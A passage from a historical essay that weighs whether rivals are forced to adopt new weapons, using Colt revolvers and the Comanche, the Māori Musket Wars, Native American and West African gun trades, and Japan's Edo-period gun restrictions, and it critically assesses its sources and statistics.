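shots per minute. For a single-shot pistol, take the same minute to reload as for a long gun. For the five-shot Paterson revolver, assume three seconds a shot and three minutes to load all five chambers with powder, ball and cap. Texas Escapes credits a Comanche archer with five or six arrows in the time a Texan took to reload a rifle, so allow one arrow every ten seconds.

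| Weapon | First 15 seconds | First minute | Per minute in a long fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot pistol | 1 | 1 | About 1 |
| Bow | 2 | 6 | 6, until the arrows run out |
| One Paterson revolver | 5 | 5 | About 1.5 |
| Two Paterson revolvers | 5 | 10 | About 1.5 |

The revolver is far ahead of the bow for the first fifteen seconds but far behind after a few minutes. A spare cylinder, loaded in advance, would help for a while, though the East Texas Historical Association notes that the owner had to take off the barrel to fit it. If that took a minute, he could fire ten shots in the first minute and a half. He would then have two empty cylinders to load by hand, and his rate would fall back to about 1.5 shots a minute. The result also depends on how fast the archer shoots. At one arrow every five seconds, he would shoot twelve in the first minute, more than even a man with two revolvers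 could fire.

Range makes little difference to this comparison. Civil War News' *A Few Thoughts on Colt Revolvers* puts a revolver's realistic limit at about 75 yards, citing a duel that Wild Bill Hickok won at roughly that distance in 1865. Hickok was a famous shot, standing on the ground, with a better pistol than the Paterson. A Ranger on a galloping horse would have had to get much closer, as would a mounted archer or a man with a single-shot pistol, and a rifle had a longer range than all these weapons.

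At Walker's Creek, fifteen Rangers with two revolvers each could fire 150 shots in half a minute, still fewer than the 240 arrows that eighty archers could in theory shoot in that time. With one rifle and one pistol each, though, the Rangers would have had only thirty shots before a long pause to reload, and the Comanche method depended on that pause. Part of the Rangers' advantage was therefore surprise, which they could not expect to last.

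### Walker's order

Colt heard about the fight more than eight months later, according to the Boerne Star's *Battle of Walker's Creek*. When the United States went to war with Mexico in 1846, he had no factory, machines or sample gun, but he still had his patent. At the end of that year he wrote to Walker, by then a captain in the US Army, about improved pistols for his men. Walker asked for a simpler and heavier gun that fired six shots. According to the Texas Ranger Hall of Fame and Museum's *Walker Colt*, the new model also had a fixed trigger with a guard, and interchangeable parts that made repairs easier.

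This led the army to order a thousand revolvers at $25 each, which rescued Colt. Eli Whitney Jr., who made muskets for the army in Connecticut, took six months to manufacture them for him. Walker's own pair reached him in Mexico four days before he died in action in October 1847. American troops had taken Mexico City the month before, so the Walker revolvers can't have had much to do with the defeat of Mexico.

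The army ordered a second thousand, and in the summer of 1847 Colt rented a factory in Hartford, Connecticut, promising five thousand guns a year. In 1849 Senator Thomas Jefferson Rusk of Texas gave the Senate a report on the revolver in the war, and Texas Reader's *Texas Rangers Talk Colt Revolvers* reprints extracts. General Joseph Lane said that at close quarters a man with a Colt was equal to three or more. Captain G. H. Tobin described a pistol that lay out in the weather for three months and then fired its two remaining chambers. Commodore E. W. Moore of the former Texas Navy knew of Colts still good after nine years of constant use, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints about Paterson quality. These men knew the revolver well but also admired it, so their testimony is better evidence that experienced horsemen wanted it than that it won their battles. The report helped overcome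 the government's remaining resistance to buying the gun.

### Who bought revolvers, and why

For most of the 1850s, the government bought few revolvers compared with the thousands that Colt shipped to California during the gold rush or to foreign heads of state, according to American Heritage. Machines did about eighty percent of the work at the Hartford factory, which was making 250 guns a day by 1857. At that rate, it could have matched the Paterson factory's entire output of pistols in about two weeks.

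Colt's most widely produced percussion pistol was also not much of a military weapon. The National Firearms Museum reports that the company made nearly 340,000 of the 1849 Pocket model over 23 years. It was a small gun with a stagecoach robbery engraved on its cylinder. A miner who slept beside his gold among armed strangers may well have felt he had to own one, but the sales figures don't separate buyers like him from, say, a Boston shopkeeper who liked the engraving.

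Colt worked hard to win both kinds of customer. He paid army officers and others to act as his agents in the West and South, and he gave engraved guns to foreign officials. At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851 he displayed five hundred revolvers and served free brandy. Research Press' *Historical Time Line* records that 25 of the exhibition guns went for sale to officers of the 12th Lancers, who were leaving for the Cape of Good Hope. Officers buying their own pistols before going to war are probably as clear a case of buying under threat as the British sales offer, but the threat did not come from other people's revolvers.

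In 1853 Colt opened a factory in London, and his timing was much better than in Paterson. Gun Mart's *The West Comes East* reports that the British Board of Ordnance asked him and a British competitor for samples in January 1854, as war with Russia approached. Five weeks later the Board ordered four thousand of his Navy revolvers, a mid-sized model, at £2 10s each. By October some ten thousand had gone to the Baltic Fleet, and in December the government ordered five thousand more for the army in the Crimea. The National Firearms Museum's *The Galleries* adds that Colt took orders from both Russia and Turkey, opposing sides in the war.

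American Heritage's claim that the London and Hartford factories together supplied 200,000 pistols for the Crimean War is hard to believe. The documented British orders come to about 15,000. Godwin, a firearms historian who volunteers at the Bath Royal Literary and Scientific Institution, puts the London output at just over 37,000 Navy revolvers between 1853 and 1856, and the National Firearms Museum adds about 11,000 Pocket models. To reach 200,000, Hartford would have had to send more than 150,000, about two years' production at its 1857 rate.

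Even those orders are ambiguous evidence that one country's adoption forced another's. Britain bought revolvers because it was about to fight a war, and Russia was buying them too. But a navy preparing to board ships would have had good reason to want six-shot pistols even if the Russians had only cutlasses.

### The patent runs out

American patents then ran for fourteen years, and Colt obtained a seven-year extension, which protected his design until 1857. According to American Heritage, he crushed attempts at infringement and kept a domestic monopoly well into the 1850s. There was little demand for the revolver in the first ten years, so the patent probably held back American competitors for about a decade after 1847. It was less useful abroad. In Britain, Robert Adams patented a rival revolver in August 1851, and the two designs competed in trials at Woolwich the following month.

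A patent also held Colt back. Rollin White left the company in December 1854 and in April 1855 patented an improvement that was important for revolvers firing metal cartridges. Shooters could load these revolvers from the rear, which would have solved the problem of slow reloading. *Colt's Manufacturing Company* reports that White's patent kept Colt's firm from making such guns, so it went on producing the old kind through the 1850s and 1860s.

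After Colt's patent expired, American rivals caught up quickly. Early in the Civil War, the gunmaker Remington offered the government revolvers at $12 while Colt was still getting $25, according to Civil War Guns' *Vulcan Hammers at Ilion's Forge* (2017). By 1863, Remington was selling essentially the same gun as Colt for about $10, against Colt's $13.75, and Colt was losing contracts, according to American Heritage's *Army Colt*.

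George's *Handgun Statistics* lists the Union government's revolver purchases by maker. Several figures appear twice, apparently by mistake, and counting each once gives a total of about 375,000 revolvers. Colt made roughly 147,000 of these, or 39 percent, and Remington about 130,000. Starr supplied nearly 48,000, and a dozen smaller makers supplied the rest. So within six or seven years of the end of Colt's patent, other makers were supplying most of the Union's new revolvers.

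In February 1864 fire destroyed the older half of the Hartford armory. Civil War Guns' *The Old Armory Fire* (2018) reports that Colt made 136,579 pistols in 1863 but only 10,406 in 1864. Civilian dealers suffered badly, but the army could buy from Remington and other makers.

The Confederacy had no such choice. Colt, who opposed Lincoln and disliked abolitionists, sold to the South as long as he could. American Heritage reports that his last five hundred guns left for Richmond three days after Fort Sumter in boxes marked "hardware". After that the supply mostly stopped. Historical Publications LLC (2022) reports that Southern workshops copied the Colt but never quite met the demand, and that most Colts in Confederate service had either been bought privately before the war or captured. The Confederates knew how the gun worked, badly wanted it and had no qualms about patents, but they didn't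 have enough factories. When people talk about stopping a weapon's spread, they usually have secrecy or law in mind rather than a shortage of factories.

### Why the Comanche lost

The Comanche should be the best test of whether the revolver forced people to adopt it, since they were among the first to face it in a pitched fight. They had traded for and captured muskets for generations, though many warriors still preferred the bow on horseback, and the calculation above shows why. Some Comanche carried revolvers by the 1860s and 1870s, but nobody appears to have counted them. A captured Colt was useful only while the powder and percussion caps lasted, and those came from traders or the enemy, whereas a Comanche could make arrows himself.

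The Comanches held out for decades without matching the Texans' guns. Their last free bands surrendered in 1875, thirty-one years after Walker's Creek. During the Civil War, when Texas had far more revolvers than Hays ever did, raids pushed the line of settlement back in places.

Disease, settlers and the loss of their bison and horses did more than the revolver to defeat the Comanche. Smallpox and cholera killed a large part of the Comanche population in 1848 and 1849. The census, which left out most Native people, counted about 213,000 people in Texas in 1850 and about 604,000 in 1860. Drought and overhunting reduced the bison on which the Comanche lived, and in the 1870s commercial hunters all but destroyed the southern herd. Giving every Comanche a revolver would not have made up for that loss. In 1874 American cavalry took the horses of several bands at Palo Duro Canyon and shot more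 than a thousand of the animals.

*The Colt Walker Dragoon*, an article in the shooting magazine *Rifle*, calls the 1858 battle of Little Robe Creek the turning point and the Walker Colt one of the deciding factors. The Rangers there fought alongside a roughly equal number of Native allies, including Tonkawa, so the revolver's effect is hard to separate from that of the extra men. *Time* more plausibly claims that Colt's invention sped up the cavalry's killing of Native Americans, which could be true even if the revolver did not decide who won.

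### Where the saying came from

The claim that Colt made men equal may well be more recent than all of this. The American broadcaster PBS lists "God created men equal, Col. Colt made them equal" among Colt's own slogans, without a date. A page hosted by Tel Aviv University describes another version as a slogan from after the Civil War, but it wrongly says Colt died before the war. He died in January 1862, after making a fortune from it. The earliest dated example of a "made us equal" version that Popik gives is the Texas newspaper column of 1952, ninety years after Colt's death. Older examples may exist, because Popik relied partly on Google results when he first wrote about the saying in 2007, and those would miss many old newspapers.

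Writers quote Colt calling his arms "the best peacemakers" and his guns his latest work on "Moral Reform", but neither remark is about equality. Walker's testimonial, which Colt was glad to have, praised the revolver as a means of keeping Native tribes and "marauding Mexicans in subjection". Colt's customers had little interest in equality. Until someone finds the slogan in an 1850s advertisement, it is safest to treat it as a later generation's joke about the revolver, not as the company's sales pitch.

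### How much pressure was there?

The revolver gave a large advantage in sudden fights at close range, especially on horseback. Men who expected such fights wanted one as soon as they had seen it work. This is the best evidence in the revolver's history that one adopter forces the rest. By 1860 a board of army officers thought the new Colt would make the finest cavalry arm the service had ever had, according to American Rifleman's *Colt's New Model Holster Pistol In The Civil War*. But the revolver was a sidearm, and rifles and artillery did most of the killing in the big wars of the period. An army without revolvers was at much less of a disadvantage than one without rifles would have been.

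The argument also requires that rivals have no better option than adopting, and the evidence for this is poor. The American army turned the revolver down for most of a decade, and no enemy took advantage. The Comanche only partly changed their weapons, yet they held out for three decades and were finally beaten mostly by hunger, disease and greater numbers. The pressure may have been stronger among civilians, since a man in a mining camp could not negotiate a treaty. Whether being armed made him or his neighbours safer is a separate question. The case that adoption was forced might be made for civilians, but it would need evidence from letters and diaries, not production totals.

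The revolver acted as an equaliser at Walker's Creek, where it helped the Rangers win although they were outnumbered about five to one. Over the following thirty years, however, it helped the stronger society more than the weaker one. The Rangers' side had the factories, the growing population and, after 1845, the United States Army.

The revolver's spread can't show that restraint is futile, because no government tried to make an agreement to keep revolvers out of use. The closest tests were Colt's patent, which courts enforced against his American competitors for years, and the wartime cut-off of supplies to the South, which left Confederate cavalry relying heavily on captured pistols. Both limits worked fairly well while they lasted. The patent needed a court that all the manufacturers had to obey, and the cut-off needed an army and a naval blockade.

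## Firearms adopted under threat in New Zealand, North America and West Africa

The claim that one adopter forces the rest has better support among peoples who bought muskets because a neighbour already had them than among buyers of revolvers, many of whom could have done without one. The clearest cases are the Māori of New Zealand, many Native American nations, and the states and villages of West Africa. None of them could make guns when they first needed them, so they bought them from European and American traders. Muskets were long guns loaded from the muzzle. Most in this trade were *flintlocks*, which struck a spark from a flint and were more reliable than the older *matchlocks*, which needed a burning cord.

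### The Musket Wars

In 1807 or 1808 Ngāpuhi, a people of northern New Zealand, lost a battle to their neighbours Ngāti Whātua, even though Ngāpuhi had muskets and Ngāti Whātua had only hand weapons. According to *Hongi Hika*, a page on the New Zealand government's NZHistory website, Ngāti Whātua ambushed them and exploited the time they needed to reload. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi war leader, survived by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers died. By 1815 he was the undisputed leader of his people and had concluded that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

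At that stage other tribes had little reason to copy Ngāpuhi. Keane's article *Musket wars*, in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, describes the early trade guns as mostly old and poor, better at frightening enemies than at hitting them. They were also very expensive. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or as many as 15 pigs. At that price, 300 muskets would have cost a tribe 60,000 baskets or up to 4,500 pigs.

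Hongi got his muskets from Europeans, whom he courted for years. According to *The Musket Wars*, by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, he and other Ngāpuhi chiefs encouraged missionaries to settle in the Bay of Islands because a mission would attract trade, though he never became a Christian. He visited Sydney in 1814, and in 1821 he came back from another trip there with hundreds of muskets. That year he heavily defeated Ngāti Pāoa at Auckland, and the next year Ngāti Maru at Thames and the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki. In 1823 he beat Te Arawa on an island in Lake Rotorua. In 1825 he finally defeated Ngāti Whātua and pursued the survivors into Waikato territory.

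The winners of these wars killed many people, enslaved others and drove whole tribes off their land. Conquest also helped the winners buy more guns. Custom required men to grow kūmara (sweet potato), but women and slaves could grow the potatoes that Europeans had introduced. Potatoes also yielded more food per hectare, so a tribe could keep more men at war, feed them on longer expeditions and trade the surplus for muskets.

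Some people who faced Ngāpuhi tried other responses before trading for guns. Watters, in *Musket wars*, also on the government's history website, lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts, the ritual seizure of property as compensation, and flight as ways to avoid a fight, and says that tribes turned to arms when these failed. Alliances sometimes worked too. The Ngāpuhi chief Te Wera made peace with Ngāti Kahungunu, settled among them and helped defend them. But these alternatives did not work well enough for most tribes, and according to NZHistory, all of them were soon trading for muskets. This is the best support in the history of guns for the premise that a threatened group has no better response than adopting the weapon itself.

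Muskets reached the tribes that could produce goods Europeans wanted, including pigs, potatoes, and the timber and flax that merchants sold in Sydney. *Trading Death*, a personal newsletter by drhsinghnz and not a strong source, calls muskets the currency of this economy and adds that it drew in Māori labour and land. For a while, tribes put much of their effort into producing goods to pay for guns. Keane describes a point at which a tribe had all the muskets it needed, stopped buying them in quantity and went back to ordinary production. The race was limited because a warrior can fire only one musket at a time.

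Māori had to learn to use muskets as well as acquire them. At first they had too little powder and shot to practise and were poor marksmen, but they improved and eventually developed tactics such as firing in controlled volleys. While they were still buying muskets, they also redesigned the *pā*, or fortified village, to defend against them. A light outer fence slowed the attackers at close range, while the defenders fired through an inner stockade from a trench. Bundles of green flax deadened incoming shot.

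### How many people died, and why the fighting slackened

The usual estimate of deaths is 20,000, but writers differ on what it counts. Watters gives it as the number of Māori killed between 1818 and the early 1830s, while Keane gives it as the likely total from direct and indirect causes over the whole period and says nobody knows the real number. According to NZHistory, the population at the time was perhaps 100,000. If both figures are roughly right, the wars killed about a fifth of the population in two decades. An episode about the wars in the University of Auckland library's media collection gives an estimate of 50,000 people killed, injured, enslaved or forced to leave their lands.

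Not all of these deaths can be attributed to muskets, since the tribes had fought before and some of the quarrels were old. The same episode covers a debate over how much muskets mattered compared with potatoes. If potatoes mattered a good deal, part of the change came from larger and longer campaigns, which the new crop would have made possible even without guns.

The common explanation for the end of the wars is that raiding stopped being worthwhile once most tribes had muskets. Some later battles fit this. Te Rauparaha, the Ngāti Toa leader who conquered much of the South Island, found Ngāi Tahu much harder to fight after they acquired guns. Waikato tribes, whom Hongi had crushed in 1822, helped defeat a Ngāpuhi war party in 1828 and repelled another in 1832.

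Yet Hongi died in 1828, and afterwards Ngāpuhi could not raise such large forces. That would have weakened their raids even if nobody else had bought a gun. Fighting also continued well after muskets were common, including an attack on a Te Arawa pā in 1836. A balance of arms probably made one-sided massacres rarer, but it did not bring peace quickly.

### Successive races in North America

Silverman (2016), in *Thundersticks*, a history of firearms among Native Americans, describes a series of regional arms races between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They began in the north-east. According to Bunk, an American history website, Dutch flintlocks arrived in the 1630s, and the Iroquois, a league of five nations in what is now New York State, took an early lead. The arms races had reached the Pacific Northwest by the eighteenth century.

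The Iroquois used their lead in firearms to raid peoples who had fewer or none. Energy Skeptic's *A book review of "Thundersticks"*, a blog post that seems to reproduce passages from Silverman's book, says such wars killed, captured or maimed tens of thousands and perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in the eastern woodlands over the century, which is a very rough estimate. According to the post, the raiding subsided only when guns had spread widely enough to create a rough balance of power. Before that, rivals who had acquired guns raided the Iroquois in turn, until no one in the region was safe. As in New Zealand, the spread of guns to the victims seems to have made the violence more mutual before it reduced it.

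Silverman argues that Native Americans wanted guns as efficient weapons, mostly for use against one another, and not mainly for their terrifying noise and smoke, as an older view held. Well-armed peoples could take captives, plunder and land from their neighbours. East of the Mississippi, the gun also became an essential tool for hunting deer, so some peoples would have bought guns even if their neighbours had been peaceful.

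*"Allese Rondade", that is to say, 'Shoot!'*, a review of the book in Origins, a history magazine based at Ohio State University, reports that groups with less access to guns, or unwilling to join the race, were the first to fall to their rivals or to colonial forces. But a people that could not get guns had no choice about adopting them, so its defeat shows only that guns gave an advantage. A direct test of whether refusal was fatal would need a people that could have bought guns and refused, and the review names none.

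### Depending on foreign powder

Societies that bought guns kept needing powder, shot and repairs. According to the historian Brian DeLay, who reviewed Silverman's book, no Native society could make guns or gunpowder. A supplier could therefore, in principle, disarm its customers by cutting off the powder. This is a weak point in the premise that rivals can obtain the technology, because buying guns did not secure the powder needed to fire them.

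Native buyers had several ways to get munitions and keep their guns working. In the south-east they played the French, Spanish and English against one another, since all three had colonies or forts nearby and wanted allies. They expected diplomatic gifts, which often included munitions. Archaeologists have found smithing tools in Native settlements, so at least some owners repaired their own guns. In Florida the Seminole bought from Cuban and British traders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016), and they melted down lead vats for ammunition.

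Competition among sellers gave the buyers some control over the guns' design. Merchants who wanted this trade had to supply light, durable, smooth-barrelled muskets, often with a decorative serpent. Juneau Empire's *New book explores how firearms changed Native America* reports that the serpent first appeared on Dutch muskets in the early seventeenth century and stayed on trade guns for almost three hundred years.

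Silverman concludes that dependence on foreign guns never kept Native nations from rising against colonial powers, and that the Seminole, Blackfeet and Lakota were still formidably armed when the United States subjugated them. This is good evidence that suppliers rarely managed to disarm them, though the Wampanoag and their allies ran short of powder when they fought the New England colonists in 1675 and 1676, which Silverman covers in a chapter titled "the fatal quest for arms during King Philip's War". Being well armed did not save the Lakota, who, like the Comanche, eventually lost to a society with far more people and factories.

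Colonial governments often disliked the gun trade and passed laws against it, but a law in one colony was of little use when traders from another would sell. The historian Daniel Richter, praising Silverman's book, describes colonists as eager to sell "in defiance of laws and their nations' interests".

### The gun-slave cycle

In West Africa, many buyers paid for guns with captives. According to the idea of a *gun-slave cycle*, rulers and merchants sold captives to Europeans for guns, then used the guns to take more captives. Neighbours needed guns to defend themselves, and Europeans wanted captives most in exchange. In 1974 the economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described this as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state had to "raid or be raided". Each state might have preferred a region without slave raiding, but a state that abstained alone would have too few guns to defend itself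 against raiders.

The sellers faced a similar problem, since any European nation that refused to sell guns would have lost business to the others. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, recounts that the Catholic Church forbade selling firearms to non-Christians, and that large sales began with Protestant traders who ignored the rule, first the Dutch and then the English. The Catholic Portuguese soon followed for fear of losing their position in the trade.

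Governments could not restrict the arms trade for long either. In April 1756, at the start of the Seven Years' War, Parliament banned private exports of gunpowder so that Britain would have enough. Liverpool merchants told the Privy Council that trade with Africa was impossible without it, and in October the Council let them resume shipments.

In the early 1680s the Royal African Company, which then ran much of England's trade with Africa, shipped about 2,600 firearms a year. The historian Joseph Inikori estimates that by the end of the eighteenth century Britain alone was sending 150,000 to 200,000 a year, and Europe as a whole 300,000 to 400,000. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings give a lower total of about 200,000 a year in the 1780s, ten times as many as a century earlier.

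The rise of Asante, in what is now Ghana, fits the theory well. Asante formed when several Akan clans united to protect themselves from Denkyira, a neighbouring state that sold gold and war captives for guns. In 1701 Asante defeated Denkyira, partly by getting firearms itself and blocking Denkyira's supply. Asante had armed itself out of fear, but it went on to dominate others as Denkyira had tried to dominate it. By 1750 it claimed most of present-day Ghana and forbade the movement of arms to its northern territories.

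### Whatley's test

Whatley, an economist at the University of Michigan, tested the cycle with annual British records from 1699 to 1807. He used customs ledgers for the value, at fixed prices, of the goods that went to buy captives and of the gunpowder exported to Africa, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade Database for the number of captives who left Africa on the same ships. He used gunpowder because the ledgers do not list guns separately. Gunpowder is also the better measure because it spoils quickly in the tropics, so a year's shipment is a fair guide to that year's firepower.

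Gunpowder and captives rose together over the century, with a correlation of 0.80 between their logarithms. But any two series that both grow will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Whatley therefore estimated the long-run relation between the series and looked at what happened the year after gunpowder moved above it. Leaving out a similar term for the price of captives, his equation is

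$$\Delta \ln S_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + (\text{recent changes in } S,\ G \text{ and } C) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $S$ is the number of captives, $G$ is gunpowder, $C$ is the value of all the goods traded for captives, $e_{t-1}$ is how far last year's gunpowder stood above its long-run level, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. If guns helped to take captives, $\alpha$ should be positive, with a delay because raids and marches to the coast take time.

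In Whatley's preferred version $\alpha$ is 0.15, so gunpowder 10 percent above its usual level one year would be followed by about 1.4 percent more captives the next. The effect in the other direction is larger. After a 10 percent rise in captives, other things equal, British gunpowder shipments rose by about 9 percent the next year and 7 percent the year after. When Whatley lets the two effects feed each other, a 1 percent increase in gunpowder raises the number of captives by about half of one percent within five years. His text gives this last figure as 50 percent, but half of one percent fits his chart, which plots the response per percentage increase in gunpowder, and his simpler regressions, which yield 0.36 to 0.40 on the same scale.

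The evidence that gunpowder produced captives is weaker than the evidence that captives attracted gunpowder. Without adjusting for how far the British dominated the ports where they traded, the estimated effect of gunpowder on captives, $\alpha$, falls to 0.12 and could easily be zero. With the adjustment, it narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level.

Whatley also reran the model with 17 other goods in place of gunpowder. In the adjusted version, four of them had a statistically significant positive effect, where chance alone would produce one or two. One was wrought iron, which may include firearms. The others were glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a class of textiles, and the estimate for glass was more precise than the one for gunpowder. Whatley suggests that craftsmen may have made beads from the glass, but beads would not have helped anyone capture people. Part of the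 gunpowder effect may have arisen because merchants with more goods could buy more captives.

As a further check, Whatley used the spare capacity of British powder mills after wars, when they sold cheaply to Africa, and estimated an effect of 0.18 to 0.19. But this spare capacity predicts gunpowder exports only weakly. The return of peace also revived Atlantic shipping in general, which his control for cargo value may not fully capture. His conclusion has also changed since an earlier draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (2014), which found the cycle only in the first half of the century.

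### Historians who doubt the cycle

Many historians of Africa have thought the theory too simple, though the ones Whatley cites all wrote before his test. John Thornton argued that African rulers bought more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own, and that European weapons did not provoke more war. Philip Curtin found a dramatic rise in gun imports to Senegambia, on the far western coast, but denied that arms explained its slave exports. He distinguished wars for captives from political wars in which captives were a by-product. A king of Asante likewise said that he did not "make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief", though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

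David Northrup argued that in the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, most guns went to ordinary people, who used them for hunting, self-defence and ceremonial firing at funerals. Later work on the Aro, a trading network there that expanded by force around 1740, casts some doubt on this. Eltis and Jennings accepted the tenfold growth in gun imports but thought volume alone could not prove a major effect. Richard Reid acknowledged "something approaching an arms race" but called the gun-slave cycle an oversimplification.

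The statistics cannot show why people raided, because a ruler who raided out of fear of his neighbours and one who raided for profit would both buy more powder and sell more captives. In 1730 the Dutch director-general at Elmina, on the Gold Coast, blamed the wars partly on the "hope of big and easy profits". The leaders of Futa Jallon, an inland state, were still short of guns in 1794 and sold slaves in large numbers to get them for protection. The gun-slave cycle probably included both kinds of buyer, but only those who bought guns out of fear were compelled to adopt them.

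Weaker communities had other options. Some built walls, moved to rugged country or paid tribute, sometimes in slaves. In Guinea-Bissau, according to the historian Walter Hawthorne, people may not have needed European weapons enough to raid for them, but they needed iron for blades and tools, and they sold captives to get it. The threat of attack there drew people into the slave trade without making them buy guns.

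### Competition between states and the speed of adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether competition speeds up adoption in general by examining twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They argue that governments often block new technology to protect established industries, but stop when the world becomes more threatening.

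They measure competition by how evenly countries share power. Each country's share $\pi_i$ is its average share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. With $n$ countries,

$$\text{concentration} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^2 - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}$$

Concentration would be 0 if four countries each held a quarter, and 0.6 if one held 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. Milner and Solstad treat lower concentration as a sign of a more competitive world, and they show that periods of lower concentration had more wars and military disputes.

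When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, the predicted growth in the use of a technology rises from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. Over ten years, use per person would grow by about half at the slower rate and by nearly three-quarters at the faster one. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption rather than after them.

Sweden's railways are a good example of what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, in which governments reform for fear of a war they have only imagined. Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, but it agreed to large public investments soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, although Sweden was not fighting and did not at first expect a direct attack. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications.

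The result is impressive but rests on less data than the main analysis's 82,567 observations suggest. Concentration has only one value for the whole world in any year, which leaves 188 yearly values, most of them close to the one before. In the yearly analysis, concentration alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the pace of adoption. Its estimated effect shrinks by about a third when the analysis controls for the spread of democracy. The paper also concedes that it is hard to separate a country's power from the technology it uses.

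The study is also only indirect evidence about armed neighbours. Milner and Solstad measure military spending by neighbouring countries and, weighted by distance, by the great powers. When this spending grows unusually fast, adoption speeds up by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, compared with 1.3 points for concentration. They also warn that their theory may fit less well for technologies such as missile guidance, whose owners work hard to keep them from others. Traders in Sydney, by contrast, sold muskets willingly.

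### The conditions behind compelled adoption

The strongest cases of people being forced to adopt muskets involved a close neighbour with guns. Distance protected people without such a neighbour until transport improved. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, far to the east of New Zealand, were out of reach of the Musket Wars until 1835, when two Māori tribes arrived by European ship, conquered them and then fought each other. Isolation had protected the Moriori as it protected Japan before Perry's steamships arrived, and it ended almost as suddenly.

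Groups that wanted firearms also needed a willing seller. In New Zealand and North America, competition between merchants and between empires made sellers easy to find. A power that controlled a trade route, as Asante did to its north, could keep its neighbours short of guns. Futa Jallon's shortage had more to do with its distance from the coast than with a lack of interest in guns.

The consequences of buying guns depended largely on what the sellers wanted in exchange. Buyers could supply potatoes and flax through labour, and deerskins and otter pelts through hunting. In West Africa, where sellers most wanted captives, and in the American south-east, where colonists also bought them, paying for a gun could mean attacking somebody else. This put much more pressure on neighbours than the guns alone would have.

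Finally, no authority above the parties could stop the buying or the raiding, though kinship sometimes limited the use of muskets. When two branches of Ngāpuhi fought each other in 1819, they used traditional weapons because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses, even though Hongi's side had access to muskets. Two years later, Hongi used muskets without restraint against more distant tribes.

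New Zealand gained a central authority in 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The Native Land Court later decreed that tribal boundaries should be those of 1840, which largely preserved the results of the Musket Wars. Tribes that had armed late could by then buy as many muskets as their enemies, but this did not get their land back. Arming early gave tribes a lasting advantage in land only because of the court's ruling.

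## Weapons that were refused, adopted late or given up

Japan is a challenge to the claim that weapons always spread. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth, argued that the Japanese took up guns eagerly in the sixteenth century and then went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Dafoe's story about Japan's gunsmiths belongs to the same tradition.

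### Japan's farm guns

Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese matchlocks by 1545, and when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up roughly 30 percent of its forces. Perrin's critics accept this, but Japanese historians have argued since the 1980s that the country never gave up its guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their case in English. Both villagers and samurai kept guns throughout the Edo period.

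Part of the confusion comes from a 1588 order in which Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord then uniting the country, told villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and firearms. His officials mostly collected blades. One list from Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. According to Enomoto, Hideyoshi mainly wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else by allowing only them to wear two swords.

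The Tokugawa shoguns did restrict guns, which is presumably the basis of Dafoe's story. In 1607 they tried to confine gunmaking to the town of Nagahama. They eventually paid smiths there a stipend, whether or not the smiths made anything, to keep them from selling to unauthorised buyers. But smiths at Sakai, another centre, still made 3,883 guns in 1653, sixteen years after the Japanese had supposedly abandoned them. Sakai's output later collapsed, to about 500 guns a year around 1700 by one count and under 50 by another, and its number of gunsmiths fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 in 1715.

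Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 of the older guns stayed in use. Enomoto reports that in 1687 villagers in Matsumoto, a domain ruled by a lord, had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain, in the south, owned 436. Farmers used guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from the crops, sometimes without live ammunition.

The rules went a little further than Enomoto suggests in presenting them as mainly about who could carry weapons, especially swords. Surveys from three domains suggest that officials confiscated about half the village guns they found: 500 of 1,040 in Matsumoto, 3,080 of 5,860 in Owari and 8,013 of about 15,000 in Kishū. From 1685 nobody could use a gun without the lord's permission. Peasants borrowed theirs from the domain under a licence written on a wooden plaque, and the village kept track of the guns. In one case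 Enomoto cites, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but the villagers thought him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted.

Guns were common, but people rarely shot one another. This may be partly because in 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that did. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that protesters could bring guns to an uprising and fire them as signals, and that lords would not fire on the protesters. The main exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637 and 1638, in which an estimated 14,000 villagers fought a government army of perhaps 120,000. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

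These arrangements depended on having one government and no foreign enemy. The shogunate made the lords spend part of their time in its capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and kept their wives and heirs there as hostages. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki. After 1638 there was no serious fighting for more than two centuries, so nobody urgently needed a better gun. Flintlocks were known in Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but they never replaced the matchlock, which the Japanese stopped improving.

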